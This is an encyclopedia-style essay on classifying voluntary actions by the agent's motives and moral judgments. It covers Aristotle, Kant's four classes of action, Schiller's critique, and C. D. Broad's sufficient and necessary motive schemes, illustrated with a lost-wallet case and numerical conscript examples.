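# Classifying voluntary actions by the agent's motives and moral judgments

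## Voluntary action, motive and moral judgment

Moral philosophers classify voluntary actions partly by the agent's belief about the morality of the act (that it is a duty, say, or that it is wrong) and the agent's motive, which is whatever attracted the agent to the act. An onlooker can see neither the belief nor the motive. The best-known schemes are Kant's division of actions that accord with duty and the twentieth-century philosopher C. D. Broad's classification by sufficient and necessary motives. Much of the interest in these schemes comes from a dispute about whether a person who does the right thing for the wrong reason, or for a merely pleasant one, deserves any credit.

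Suppose six people each find a wallet with cash and an address inside, and each returns it to its owner untouched. Ada believes she ought to return it, and she wants to do what is right because it is right. That desire is the duty motive. Ben also believes he ought to return it, but he acts out of sympathy for the owner, whom he imagines searching his pockets in a panic. Carla agrees that she ought to return it, but she does so for the reward. Sympathy and the wish for gain are both inclinations, which include every desire other than the duty motive.

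Dev wants to do right and also hopes for a reward, so he has a composite motive. Broad uses "motive-component" for a belief about an act that attracts the agent towards it or repels the agent from it. Dev has two motive-components in favour of returning the wallet and at least one against, since he could use the cash. His hope of a reward is a sufficient motive if he would have returned the wallet without the wish to do right, despite the same temptation to keep the money. It is a necessary motive if he would not have returned the wallet without it. If each of his two motives for returning it was sufficient, his action is overdetermined and neither motive was necessary.

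Elif thinks she ought to keep the money because her children need it more than the stranger who owns it, but she gives it back out of pity for him. Voluntarily acting against one's own judgment of what one ought to do is called akrasia, from the Greek for lack of self-control. Farid returns the wallet as he would a dropped glove, without thinking about right or wrong.

### What makes an action voluntary

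All six act voluntarily, because each knows what he or she is doing and nobody physically forces them. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, wanted a test of this kind because people praise and blame one another for voluntary acts, and pardon or even pity the person for the rest. He allowed two excuses, force and ignorance. Force means that the source of the movement lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. If a stronger man forces Carla's fingers open and the wallet drops into its owner's lap, Carla has not voluntarily returned it.

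For Aristotle, ignorance excuses only when it concerns the particular facts: what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument, how hard, and to what end. His examples include a man who let off a catapult when he meant only to show how it worked, and Merope, who mistook her son for an enemy. A woman who returns a dropped coat without knowing there is a wallet in the pocket is also ignorant of a particular fact. Aristotle classed such an act as involuntary if the agent later regrets it, and as merely "not voluntary" if she does not mind.

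He did not allow the excuse for people who are ignorant of right and wrong, since others blame them for that ignorance. So Elif's action is voluntary whether or not she is correct about what she owes her children. He also counted acts from anger and appetite as voluntary. Otherwise, he argued, children and animals would never act voluntarily, and people could take credit for noble acts while disowning base ones that come from the same passions.

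Aristotle's hard case is a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save himself and his crew. Nobody throws goods away for the sake of it, but any sensible person in his place would do the same. Aristotle called such actions "mixed", meaning partly voluntary and partly involuntary (Broad's later use of the word, for motives, is unrelated). But Aristotle considered them closer to voluntary, because "voluntary" and "involuntary" apply to the moment of action, and at that moment losing the cargo is worth choosing. He also argued that the captain moves his own limbs and could keep them still.

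The same reasoning covers a man whose family a tyrant holds hostage to make him do something base. In such cases, people praise someone who endures disgrace for a great end, blame someone who endures it for a trifle, and pardon someone who gives way under pressure no human being could withstand. Aristotle thought no threat could excuse some acts, and he found it absurd to say that Alcmaeon, in Euripides' play, was "forced" to kill his mother. According to Aquinas Online's *The Nature of Voluntary Action*, Thomas Aquinas agreed with Aristotle about the cargo, holding that the captain acts voluntarily in the here and now and involuntarily only in a relative sense. Aquinas added that fear generally lessens guilt.

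Someone who returns a lost wallet because the owner's brother has threatened to break his arm therefore acts voluntarily, and his motive is fear. Anyone who sorts actions by motive can readily accept this, since they can count fear as an inclination, like sympathy and greed.

Aristotle's test is shallow because it considers only the agent's knowledge and the immediate source of the movement. Later philosophers often wanted more. Descartes, for instance, traced voluntary action to a soul that nothing outside it could affect. Queloz (2021), in *The essential superficiality of the voluntary and the moralization of psychology*, argues that the idea of voluntary action is useful only while it stays shallow. He adopts Bernard Williams's definition, on which people act voluntarily when they do something intentionally and in a normal state of mind, which excludes sleepwalking and hypnosis. "Deepening"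 this idea means also requiring that the agent's will be ultimately free of every influence beyond the agent's control.

People want to deepen the concept of voluntary action because they want to be fair. It seems unfair to blame people for what is due to luck, including their temperament and upbringing. But if voluntary actions had to be free of such luck, none would qualify, because every action can be traced back to genes, parents or circumstances. The concept could then no longer distinguish someone who burns down a house on purpose from someone who does it in his sleep, which is what people needed it for.

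Queloz grants that the unfairness remains, as does a tension between human psychology and the demand that luck play no part in what people answer for. Someone who holds to that demand may conclude that nobody deserves credit for returning a wallet. Ada and Carla would still have returned theirs for different reasons, so one could still classify their actions. Unlike Aristotle, Queloz would exclude coerced acts from the voluntary, arguing that a person under threat loses control of what he does. Williams and Elizabeth Anscombe called such acts voluntary and dealt with the excuse separately. Their approach is more useful for studying motives because it includes the finder who acts out of fear.

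### Intention and motive

An intention is what the agent means to bring about, and a motive is what attracts the agent to it. Ada and Carla both intend the owner to have his wallet back, but their motives differ.

Criminal lawyers rely heavily on this distinction but have struggled to define it. In *The Unity of Motive*, Güver (2024) discusses the English case of Inglis, in which a mother gave her son, who was in a coma after a head injury, a lethal injection of heroin. The court convicted her of murder because she had meant to kill him. It made no difference to the verdict that she had done it to end his suffering. Her motive, compassion, seems to be an emotion that caused her to act. But a burglar's motive for entering a building is to steal, which seems to be a further aim he hopes to achieve by entering. Some legal writers have concluded that "motive" has two senses.

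Güver thinks it has one, and that motives are desires. On his account, a desire is a disposition to behave in ways aimed at satisfying it, so it both causes an action and gives the action its purpose. Whenever an emotion serves as a motive, it contains a desire that can be stated. The mother's compassion, for example, was a desire to release her son from suffering. There is no motive without such a desire, so someone who is startled and shrieks at a face in the window does not shriek from a motive of fear.

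An agent usually has many desires at once, and Güver counts only the "focal" ones as motives. A focal desire is the outermost desire at work in the agent whose satisfaction completes what the agent is doing. He contrasts this with the more popular view that a person's motive is whatever she wants for its own sake. For example, a woman queuing for ice cream has the motive of eating ice cream. She may want it only to cool down, and want to cool down only as part of a happy life, but her desire for happiness does almost nothing to steer her towards the stand. If she reaches into her bag and finds her wallet gone, her motive for rummaging immediately becomes finding the wallet, even if she goes back to the queue afterwards.

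So Carla's bus ride and her ring at the doorbell are means, and her motive is to get the reward. Dev has two focal desires. Güver allows this, but he thinks a person can act on only a limited number of conscious motives at once, because each requires its own planning.

Where to stop is less clear than the ice-cream case suggests. For conscious motives, Güver stops at the furthest desire on which the agent took herself to be acting. A mistake would be harmless in Carla's case, since her desire for the reward and her desire for the shoes she will buy with it are both inclinations. A mistake matters more when the nearer desire is moral and the further one is not. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) recalls how Flaubert's Emma Bovary sews for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen between one lover and the next. Arpaly suggests that Emma wants to be moral, but is less in love with morality than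 with the romance of it. Emma acts from duty if we stop at her wish to be moral, but from an inclination if we go one desire further.

Motive and intention can also occur separately. A wife may have a motive to kill her rich husband but never intend to. People who doodle through a lecture do it intentionally, but probably without a motive. Farid may be something like the doodler, or he may have had an ordinary wish to help that he never thought of in moral terms.

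Motives can be detected in behaviour to some extent, at least across large numbers of people. According to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*, researchers who planted "lost" wallets received more emails about them when there was a key inside. A key is useless to the finder but valuable to the owner, so the increase may reflect concern for the owner, though it does not identify which of the people who emailed felt that concern.

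### What the agent judges

A moral judgment here is the agent's own belief about the act. A finder may believe that returning the wallet is required or, if he was brought up on "finders keepers", that it is only permitted. He may believe, as Elif does, that it is wrong, or he may think it good but beyond his duty. The philosopher Ruth Chang made this last distinction in an interview with NPR (2016), where she said that a finder has a basic obligation to try to return a wallet, but that past a certain point the effort goes beyond the call of duty. So the same finder can judge that he must ring the number on a business card but need not cross the country by night train.

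Farid makes no judgment, which is different from judging that the act is permitted. Someone who has decided that he may either return the wallet or keep it has considered the matter.

Any of these beliefs can be false. If Chang is right about the obligation, Ada's judgment is true and Elif's is false, though they do the same thing. A person who keeps the wallet because he sincerely believes in "finders keepers" does wrong with a clear conscience. This is easy to forget when describing akrasia, because the usual examples involve people who judge correctly but act wrongly. Elif does the right thing by acting against her judgment, and would have acted wrongly if she had followed it and kept the money.

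### Rightness and moral worth

An act is right if it is the one morality calls for, and on a common view its rightness does not depend on the agent's motive. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is morally right, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. He wrote that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has a great deal to do with the worth of the agent.

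The Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies objected that surely nobody would call it right for a tyrant to save his enemy from drowning in order to torture him. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant intends something different from what an ordinary rescuer intends, and his rescue is only the first step in an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. A finder who returns a wallet in order to see where the owner keeps the silver is in the same position as the tyrant. Carla is not, because wanting payment does not change the act.

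Mill's reply is harder to defend if Güver is right that a person's focal desire and her furthest intention usually have the same content. The thief's plan to come back for the silver is then both a motive and an intention, as is Carla's plan to collect a reward. Mill would need another way to decide which further aims change the act. Perhaps they change it only when they include wronging somebody, and accepting a reward wrongs nobody. Mill could then keep his verdicts, but he would have to give up the rule that intention determines whether an act is right and motive never affects it.

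Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for a right act, and it depends on why the agent did it. Arpaly, who extends the term to blame for wrong acts, gives the example of two people who donate the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely on her accountant's advice. The donors do not deserve the same praise, although their gifts are equally desirable. Arpaly uses this distinction to reject the classroom claim that Kantians care about motives and utilitarians only about results. Kant never denied that a person can do the right thing for profit, and a utilitarian can consistently hold that consequences determine what is right while motives help to determine how much praise is due. Mill was thinking largely of character, the habitual disposition that a motive reveals. Moral worth belongs to the single act, so even a lifelong miser may earn it on one occasion.

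The terms vary in meaning. Rozeboom, in *The Motives for Moral Credit*, points out that Kant used "moral worth" more narrowly, for acts in which people hold themselves to their duty against contrary inclinations. Rozeboom also prefers "credit" to "praise", because people deserve credit for right acts too mundane to praise, such as returning a wallet.

Philosophers disagree about which motives earn that credit. Ada acted because the act was right. Ben acted because the owner was in distress and needed his wallet. Such facts are right-making reasons, meaning that they make returning the wallet right. Someone could think Ben deserves as much credit as Ada, more, or none.

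Classifying any of the six requires knowing both what the agent judged and what moved the agent, because neither determines the other. Ada, Ben and Carla all judged that they ought to return the wallet, but each acted from a different motive. Ben and Elif both acted out of sympathy, but Elif did so against her own judgment.

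## Kant's division of actions that accord with duty

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), began from the claim that only a good will is good without limitation. Courage and self-control are usually good, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its full worth even if misfortune prevents it from achieving anything. To find out what makes a will good, Kant looked at people who do their duty despite an inner obstacle, such as grief or a cold temperament, because he thought the obstacle makes a good will easier to see. The Kant scholar Jens Timmermann regards this as a crucial change of topic, from good willing to acting from duty. The two differ, since someone with no contrary desires could have a good will without ever feeling bound by a duty.

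Kant sorted actions into four classes:

- Acts contrary to duty, such as keeping a wallet one ought to return.
- Acts that accord with duty, which the agent does from self-interest, as Carla did.
- Acts that accord with duty, which the agent does from an immediate inclination. An inclination is immediate if the agent wants to do the act itself and not for some further gain, as Ben did.
- Acts from duty, such as Ada's.

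Kant dismissed acts contrary to duty in one sentence, arguing that nobody can do from duty what conflicts with duty. This argument misses a case if moral judgments can be false. If Elif had kept the money because she falsely judged that keeping it was right, she would have acted contrary to duty out of a wish to do her duty, and her action would fit none of the four classes.

Kant also thought it easy to tell whether someone acts from duty or from self-interest. He thought it much harder to tell whether people act from duty when they already like doing what they ought to do, and most of his examples are about such people.

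### The shopkeeper, the unhappy man and the philanthropist

Kant's shopkeeper works in a busy market and charges everyone the same price, including children. His customers get honest service, but his own advantage requires it, so his honesty is no reason to believe that he acts from duty. Nor is there any reason to suppose that he loves his customers too much to favour one over another. The shopkeeper is honest throughout the example, and Kant asks only why. To bring out the motive, one has to change the market, as Simmons (1989) does in *Kant on Moral Worth*. Once the shopkeeper in that version has cornered the market, the wish for profit may lead her to cheat.

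Kant's next example is staying alive, which he considered a duty that everyone also has an immediate inclination to fulfil. He therefore found no moral worth in the anxious care that most people take of themselves. He then imagined a man who has lost all taste for life through misfortune and hopeless grief. This man wishes for death but keeps himself alive from duty, not from inclination or fear.

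The philanthropist is the most controversial case. At first he enjoys making others happy, with no thought of vanity or profit. Kant called such help amiable and said it deserves praise and encouragement, but he denied that it has any "true moral worth". He ranked it with acts from the love of honour, which sometimes happen to serve the common good. Then the man suffers a grief that extinguishes his feeling for others. He still has the means to help people in need, but their distress no longer moves him. If he "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps solely from duty, his act has moral worth for the first time.

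The man, his resources, the need and the help all stay the same, but he loses his sympathy and starts to act from duty. Because both changes happen together, the comparison cannot show whether losing the sympathy added anything to the worth of the act.

Kant also describes an honest man who never had much sympathy for others, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings patiently and expects them to do the same. By helping people from duty, he can give himself a "far higher worth" than a good-natured temperament could. Kant's last example is a man with gout who would rather enjoy his food now and suffer for it later. He wants happiness in general, but that desire is too vague to outweigh a definite pleasure. He still has an indirect duty to look after his happiness, since misery tempts people to do wrong. If he looks after it from duty, his conduct has moral worth.

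### Maxims

In all these examples, Kant looked for moral content in the agent's maxim. A maxim is the "subjective principle" of a person's willing, meaning the rule she acts on. Kant contrasted it with a practical law, the principle every rational being would act on if reason had full control over desire.

Simmons gives two maxims that a shopkeeper might have: always to be honest in her dealings with others, and always to give the right change in competitive circumstances. Her customers get the right change today on either maxim, but only acting on the first is morally worthy. Maxims are more general than the motives discussed so far. Carla wanted this reward for this wallet, but her maxim may have been to return lost property whenever it pays. We can work out from her maxim what she would do with a wallet whose owner is poor.

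Kant located the worth of the philanthropist's act in its maxim by elimination. The worth cannot lie in the relief the act brings, because other causes could have brought the same relief without involving anyone's will. It also cannot lie in any principle that gets its motive from the expected relief. This leaves the maxim, the principle on which the philanthropist decided to act, considered apart from what he hoped to achieve.

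Kant presented this as the second of three propositions about duty, but never said which was the first. According to Timmermann, the omission has baffled generations of interpreters. A likely candidate is that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. The third proposition is that duty is "the necessity of an action from respect for the law". Respect is a feeling, but Kant did not count it as an inclination, because people produce it in themselves by recognising that a law binds them.

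### Does inclination produce right action only by luck?

In his preface, Kant gave a reason for distrusting inclination. If people conform to the moral law but not for its own sake, he wrote, their conformity is "only contingent and precarious", because a nonmoral motive sometimes produces lawful acts but more often unlawful ones.

The argument starts from the fact that an inclination aims at something other than doing right, such as profit or another person's happiness. Whether the act that achieves this aim is also right depends on the circumstances. So when someone does right from inclination, the motive only happens to match the duty, and in other circumstances it could have led to a wrong act. If an agent deserves no moral credit for a coincidence, acts from inclination have no moral worth.

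This argument works well against the shopkeeper, who is honest only while he has competitors, but it is less convincing against the philanthropist. Kant offered no evidence for his factual claim that such motives more often lead to wrong acts, and someone who enjoys making others happy probably does right most of the time.

The story of the grieving philanthropist shows one way sympathy can fail: it may run out when a man is busy with his own troubles. The philosopher Barbara Herman devised an example, discussed in course notes from Pomona College, in which sympathy fails even if it never runs out. A sympathetic man sees someone struggling with a heavy box and wants to help, even though the box is full of art stolen from a museum. Steadier sympathy would only make him more likely to help with the theft.

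The Pomona College notes raise two objections. One is that sympathy also extends to victims. David Hume, who considered benevolence the central moral virtue, thought that people sympathise with the public good as well as with individuals, so the man might feel for the museum's visitors as much as for the thief. The other is that any motive, including duty, can lead a person to do wrong, because having a motive is different from knowing what is right. People have done horrible things because they thought it was their duty, and someone might feel bound to send so much famine aid that it ruins the farmers in the country receiving it. A student in the class replied that people who badly want to do right will at least work hard to find out what is right, and the teacher admitted having no good answer.

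The student's reply contains the best part of Kant's argument. Learning that the art is stolen gives the sympathetic man no reason to put down the box unless he also happens to feel sympathy for the museum. Someone who wants to do right has a reason as soon as she learns this, because she has made a mistake by her own standard. So even steady sympathy fails Kant's test, since a person can be very sympathetic and still not care whether the act is right.

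But "luck" is a strong word for this. Ben would have returned the wallet to almost any owner, and he may well do right more often than someone who strongly wants to do right but has poor judgment. Denying him credit also requires the premise that credit depends on caring about rightness as such. Anyone who thinks it is enough to care about the owner's distress will reject that premise.

Beiser (2005), in *Dispute with Kant*, finds a different reason in Kant for denying moral worth to kindly feelings. They are gifts of nature that require no effort of will, so the agent deserves no credit for acting on them. On this reading, the agent is lucky to have the temperament, however reliably it leads to right acts. Kant's remarks on the biblical command to love one's enemies support this reading. He argued that nobody can command a feeling, so the command must be to help one's enemies from duty.

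As Beiser points out, this second reason leaves open whether people deserve credit for acting on feelings they have worked to acquire. It also depends on the demand that luck play no part in what people are held responsible for. As the discussion of Queloz showed, someone who applies that demand strictly enough may end up denying credit to everybody.

### Schiller's joke

Simmons begins his paper by quoting comic verses by the poet Friedrich Schiller, in which a man complains, "Gladly I serve my friends, but alas I do it with pleasure", and worries that he is therefore not virtuous. He is told to try to despise his friends and then do his duty to them with aversion. If Kant's view really has this consequence, Ben should have learned to dislike the owner before returning the wallet.

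Kant's defenders reply that he removed inclination from his examples to make the duty motive visible, and that he did not condemn inclination. While the philanthropist still enjoys helping, nobody can tell whether he would help without the enjoyment. Once grief has taken that enjoyment away, only duty can explain why he helps. The text supports this reply. Kant never told anyone to get rid of a helpful inclination, and he said that acting from duty is hard to detect when an immediate inclination is also present and that hindrances make a good will "shine forth".

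H. J. Paton, a twentieth-century commentator on Kant, accused Schiller of missing this point. Beiser shows that Schiller had made it himself in his essay *On Grace and Dignity* (1793), explaining that people prefer to see inclination in conflict with duty so that they can be certain inclination did not decide the matter. In a letter of the same year, Schiller also agreed with Kant that only respect for the law, and no inclination, however refined, makes an act moral. Beiser concludes that the verses made fun of a common misreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friedrich Schiller* similarly says that Schiller "almost certainly did not hold" that Kant thought duty and inclination entirely incompatible.

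Schiller complained that Kant's wording suggested "a dark and monkish asceticism" and that Kant lacked an account of good character. Beiser explains the second point with two men, Bloggs and Jones, who both visit a sick friend from duty. Bloggs goes resentfully and Jones goes happily. Their acts are equally moral because they have the same motive, but Schiller thought that a virtuous person has learned to like doing his duty. According to Guyer's *Schiller and Kant on Grace and Beauty* (2023), Schiller wanted inclination and duty to be in harmony for aesthetic reasons, but he agreed with Kant that duty should always prevail when they conflict.

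Kant answered Schiller in a footnote to a later book on religion. He insisted that the concept of duty involves constraint, but he also wrote, in a passage that Simmons quotes, that a heart "happy in the performance of its duty" is a mark of genuine virtue. Bloggs's resentment therefore does not make him more virtuous, and Kant does not advise people to despise their friends.

The isolation reply does not apply, however, to a man who serves his friends purely from affection. If he never acts on a moral maxim, Kant does deny that his help has moral worth, and Simmons thinks this follows from the core of the theory and needs no apology. Kant also ranked the cold man who helps from duty above the warm man who helps only from sympathy. The Pomona College notes object, on Hume's behalf, that people who are helped grudgingly feel they must apologise and avoid asking again. The discomfort behind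 Schiller's verses is reasonable, though the verses misrepresent Kant's advice.

### Two motives, or no moral judgment

If Kant removed sympathy only to make the duty motive visible, one would like to know what he thought of a philanthropist who has both. His examples do not include one:

| | No duty motive | Duty motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Sympathy** | Before his grief: no moral worth | No example |
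| **No sympathy** | He has no reason to help | After his grief: moral worth |

The missing case is common, since most people have several motives for what they do. Dev's case raises the same problem, with the hope of a reward instead of sympathy. Kant wrote that an action from duty must set aside "the influence of inclination". This may mean that, to act from duty, Dev must not hope for a reward at all, or only that the hope must not help motivate him.

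Simmons takes the more lenient view. He imagines a shopkeeper with both a moral and a selfish motive for honesty, each strong enough to produce the act alone. He thinks her act has moral worth if her maxim is to be honest without exception, so that she would have been honest even if she had a monopoly. Richard Henson and Herman have proposed different conditions. Any such condition is hard to apply if Kant was right that people's motives are obscure even to themselves.

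Kant's division also only partly accounts for the agent's moral judgments. An act can accord with duty whatever the agent believes about it. The shopkeeper belongs to the same class whether he thinks overcharging is wrong or has never thought about it. Only acting from duty requires a moral judgment, since a person who does something because it is a duty must believe that it is one. The division therefore puts Elif in the same class as Ben, although she acted against her own judgment and he followed his.

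Kant also provided no class for choices that no duty covers, such as what to have for lunch, though he certainly believed that there are some. Simmons cites a later work in which Kant criticised the "fantastically virtuous" man who finds a duty at every step.

Farid is the hardest of the six to place. He made no moral judgment, so he did not act from duty, and he was not after a reward. One could say he had an immediate inclination to give people back their things. But Kant's example of someone who helps from immediate inclination was a man who delights in the happiness of others, and Farid may have acted from habit, without any such delight.

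## Broad's classification by sufficient and necessary motives

Kant gave no example of someone who wants to do right and also likes what he is doing, and his classes have no clear place for someone like Farid, who never thinks about right and wrong. C. D. Broad, a professor of moral philosophy at Cambridge, tried to cover both cases. In *Conscience and Conscientious Action*, Broad (1940) asked what makes an action "conscientious". Tribunals all over England were then hearing claims to exemption from military service, and Broad recalled in his *Preface* (1971) to a collection of his essays that they prompted him to think harder about the question than he otherwise would have. His answer amounts to listing the agent's motives for and against the act, and then asking what the agent would have done without some of them.

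### Listing the motives and taking them away

Suppose a man is considering an act that he believes would be unpleasant for him, please his mother, and break a promise to his father. His belief about his mother is a motive-component for the act, and the other two are motive-components against it. He may have further beliefs about the act that leave him unmoved. If he goes ahead, he acts "because of" all the components for the act and "in spite of" all those against it. Broad called the resultant of all these components the agent's total motive.

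One component may be the belief that the act is right, which makes the act attractive to anyone who has the duty motive. The belief need not be true to have this effect. Broad thought that even people who deny that anything is really right or wrong could accept this, just as people who deny that ghosts exist can accept that believers feel afraid in a room they think is haunted.

Once the list is complete, one asks whether the duty motive was the only component in favour of the act. If it was not, one imagines removing every other component in favour to see whether the duty motive was sufficient. Then one restores those components and imagines removing the duty motive to see whether it was necessary.

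The opposing components have to stay the same throughout, because whether a motive is sufficient or necessary depends on what opposes it. Dev's wish to do right might be enough to make him return a wallet containing £40, but not one containing £4,000.

Broad also required the agent to have reflected honestly, which means trying his utmost to learn the relevant facts, weighing them as well as he can, and doing his best to allow for every source of bias. The agent must then have concluded that the act is probably the most right, or the least wrong, of those open to him. He need not be certain, since he has to do one thing or another.

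Some questions take more work to reflect on honestly than others. Someone who has made a promise can usually tell without expert knowledge what would break it. Someone trying to do as much good as possible, however, has to forecast the remote effects of each alternative, and Broad thought that a person who doesn't bother to do so is misusing his conscience. A man deciding whether to fight in a war therefore has far more to look into than a person who finds a wallet.

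The agent may still be wrong after all this reflection. Broad imagined a high-minded Thug, a member of one of the gangs that robbed and killed travellers in India, who conscientiously practises murder, and a high-minded official who conscientiously has him executed for it. Both men can meet Broad's conditions even though they cannot both be right about the murders.

Broad used the answers to define these classes:

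- **Purely conscientious:** the agent meets the two conditions on judgment, and the duty motive is the only component in favour of the act.
- **Predominantly conscientious:** the agent meets the same conditions and has other motives for the act, but the duty motive is both sufficient and necessary. Broad grouped these actions with the purely conscientious ones as "fully conscientious".
- **Semi-conscientious, with duty sufficient but superfluous:** the duty motive would have produced the act alone, but the other motives would have produced it too.
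- **Semi-conscientious, with duty indispensable but inadequate:** the agent would not have acted without the duty motive, but it needed help.
- **Contra-conscientious:** the agent believes that some other act open to him is more right or less wrong. This is akrasia, and Elif's return of the wallet is an example.
- **Non-conscientious:** the agent acts without considering whether the act or its alternatives are right or wrong, as Farid did.
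- **Potentially conscientious:** a non-conscientious act that the agent would have judged the most right or least wrong if he had considered the matter, and would then have done for that reason, either alone or with other motives that were superfluous and insufficient.

Broad added that one could define a potentially contra-conscientious act similarly. Presumably it would be one that the agent would have done even if he had stopped to think and judged it wrong.

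Broad's condition of honest reflection excludes some people who act solely from a sense of duty. A man who enlists only because he thinks it is his duty, but who took that belief from a recruiting poster without considering whether it was true, has not acted conscientiously in Broad's sense. He has not acted against his judgment either, and Broad had no separate name for such dutiful but careless acts.

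### Five conscripts

Broad gives the example of a man who decides, after reflection, that he ought to do military service. The duty motive attracts him to it, and so does his dislike of having his friends think him a coward. Fear and love of comfort are among the motives that hold him back.

Broad gave no numbers, but adding some makes his classes easier to compare. Suppose that each motive has a strength, and that a man enlists if the strengths of his motives for enlisting add up to more than those against. Suppose also that fear has a strength of 4 and love of comfort a strength of 2, so the total against enlisting is 6. Five men have these same motives against enlisting, and each has concluded after honest reflection that he ought to enlist.

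| | Duty motive | Dislike of seeming cowardly | Is duty sufficient? | Is duty necessary? | Broad's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **George** | 8 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Purely conscientious |
| **Harold** | 8 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Predominantly conscientious |
| **Ivor** | 8 | 7 | Yes | No | Semi-conscientious (duty superfluous) |
| **Jack** | 4 | 4 | No | Yes | Semi-conscientious (duty inadequate) |
| **Kenneth** | 3 | 7 | No | No | None |

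George does not care what his friends think, so duty is his only motive for enlisting. Harold cares a little, but his duty motive has a strength of 8 against an opposition of 6, so he would enlist even without that concern. The concern has a strength of only 3, and he would stay at home if it were his only motive for enlisting. Broad thought it would be absurd to deny that Harold acts conscientiously merely because he also has a motive that is neither necessary nor sufficient for him to enlist.

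Ivor's action is overdetermined, since 8 and 7 are each greater than 6. Broad found this case "difficult and doubtful". People will want to call Ivor conscientious if they notice that his duty motive was enough, but not if they notice that he would have enlisted without it. Jack's case divides people for a different reason. His two motives add up to 8, but neither is enough alone. He would have stayed at home if he had not thought it right to go, or if nobody would have called him a coward.

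Broad did not settle either case, and "semi-conscientious" is a poor label to cover both, because the two men differ on both of the questions he used to build his scheme. If their friends stopped caring about courage, or if both men lost the wish to do right, Ivor would still enlist and Jack would not.

Kenneth judges, correctly by his own standards, that he ought to enlist, and the thought attracts him. But his duty motive, with a strength of 3, could not have overcome his fear and love of comfort on its own, and his dislike of seeming cowardly would have overcome them without it. Since his duty motive is neither sufficient nor necessary, his action is neither fully conscientious nor semi-conscientious. It is not contra-conscientious either, because he does what he thinks is right.

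Kenneth's action has no name in Broad's 1940 scheme. It is not "non-conscientious", because Kenneth considered right and wrong. Broad introduced that word just after saying that many actions belong to none of the other classes, but he explained that people do these actions without considering right and wrong. His definition of "potentially conscientious" also refers to what the agent would have judged if he had considered the matter. The gap is surprising because actions like Kenneth's must be common. Carla's is another example if she had some wish to do right but would have returned the wallet only for the reward.

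An action's class also depends on the strength of the opposition. If *d* is the strength of the man's duty motive, *s* the strength of his dislike of seeming cowardly, and *r* the total resistance, he enlists when *d* + *s* > *r*. His duty motive is sufficient if *d* > *r* and necessary if *s* ≤ *r*, so an action done from both motives is predominantly conscientious only if *s* ≤ *r* < *d*.

For Ivor, *d* is 8 and *s* is 7. While the resistance is below 7, either motive alone would be enough. If growing fear raises the resistance to 7.5, only the duty motive is enough alone, and his action becomes predominantly conscientious. At 8 he needs both motives, so his action falls into the same class as Jack's. At 15 he stays at home, although he cares as much about doing right as he did before.

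Broad's classes describe what an agent's wish to do right contributed on one occasion, not how strong the wish is. Ivor can therefore count as more conscientious simply by becoming more frightened, because his action then depends more on that wish.

Broad thought that purely conscientious actions like George's must be very rare. Everyone fears death and wounds and dislikes seeming a coward, so a man has a nonmoral motive for his choice whether he enlists or refuses. Broad doubted that a tribunal could do its job satisfactorily, because to call an action predominantly conscientious or semi-conscientious, it has to judge what the man would have done if his motives had been different.

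### Farid on reflection

Farid's return of the wallet is non-conscientious. He would surely have said yes if asked whether he ought to return it, but that may not be enough to make the action potentially conscientious, because Broad's definition is stricter than it looks.

Suppose that Farid returns the wallet without any thought of duty. He has an ordinary wish to help, with a strength of 5, and his only motive against returning it is the dull walk, with a strength of 2, so his wish to help is enough. If he had reflected, he might also have acquired a duty motive with a strength of 8. But his wish to help would still have been enough, so the duty motive would have been superfluous. He would have been like Ivor, whom Broad did not count as fully conscientious.

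This problem affects any non-conscientious action that already has motives behind it. Because the agent acted without the duty motive, his other motives must together have been strong enough to produce the act. Adding duty can make the act predominantly conscientious only if reflection also changes something else. Farid might think about what the cash could buy. If that raised the opposition to 6, his wish to help would no longer be enough, and he would return the wallet only because he also had the duty motive. Potential conscientiousness therefore depends on what else comes to mind during reflection.

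### Broad's earlier scheme

In *Analysis of Some Ethical Concepts* (1928), Broad sorted motives without giving duty a special place. He considered a man who prefers one act to another both because it will be pleasanter for himself and because its consequences will be pleasanter for others. As in 1940, he held the opposing motives constant and asked which of the man's motives would have been enough on its own.

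If exactly one of the man's motives would have been enough by itself, his motive is "unmixed". If more than one would have been, it is "alternatively mixed", and if none would have been, it is "conjunctively mixed". An unmixed motive can still be composite. Harold has two motives for enlisting, but his motive is unmixed because only the duty motive would have been enough by itself. Ivor's motive is alternatively mixed and Jack's is conjunctively mixed.

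Kenneth's motive is also unmixed, because his dislike of seeming cowardly was sufficient and his duty motive was not. Broad's 1928 scheme therefore covers his action. In that paper, Broad defined a conscientious action as one whose single sufficient motive is the belief that the chosen alternative is better on the whole than any other. He noted that an action may have a single sufficient motive of some other kind, as Kenneth's does. Broad's later classes, which he built around the duty motive, name the ways duty can combine with other motives but no longer include a description that fits Kenneth.

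The two schemes can also disagree about a man with three motives. Suppose Lionel has a duty motive of 8, a dislike of seeming cowardly of 4, and a wish to see the world of 4, against the usual 6. Only the duty motive is sufficient alone, so by the 1928 definition his motive is unmixed and his action is conscientious. In 1940 Broad added a test of whether a motive is necessary. Lionel's duty motive fails it, because his other two motives come to 8 and together would have got him into the army without any thought of duty. By the 1940 definitions, his duty motive is therefore sufficient but superfluous, and his action is only semi-conscientious.

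Broad was also stricter about reflection in 1940 than in 1928. In the earlier paper, an action based on ignorance or a mistaken belief could still be conscientious, though he called it "imperfect". The man who believed the recruiting poster could therefore have acted conscientiously by that paper's definition.

#### Preferring one act to each alternative

In the earlier scheme, Broad was also more careful about the agent's alternatives. He pointed out that choosing an act means preferring it to every alternative the agent has in mind, including doing nothing, and that the agent may have a different motive for each preference. He therefore applied his tests to one pair of alternatives at a time.

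An agent's motives for preferring one act to another include what attracts him to the chosen act and what repels him from the alternative. They also include any feature that both acts share but that the chosen act has in a form he likes better. A feature may belong to the act itself, such as its being pleasant, or to its consequences, or it may be a relation between the act and the existing situation. For example, Broad thought many people would refuse to do something simply because it would be ungrateful to a benefactor, even if they expected to enjoy it and expected no worse consequences.

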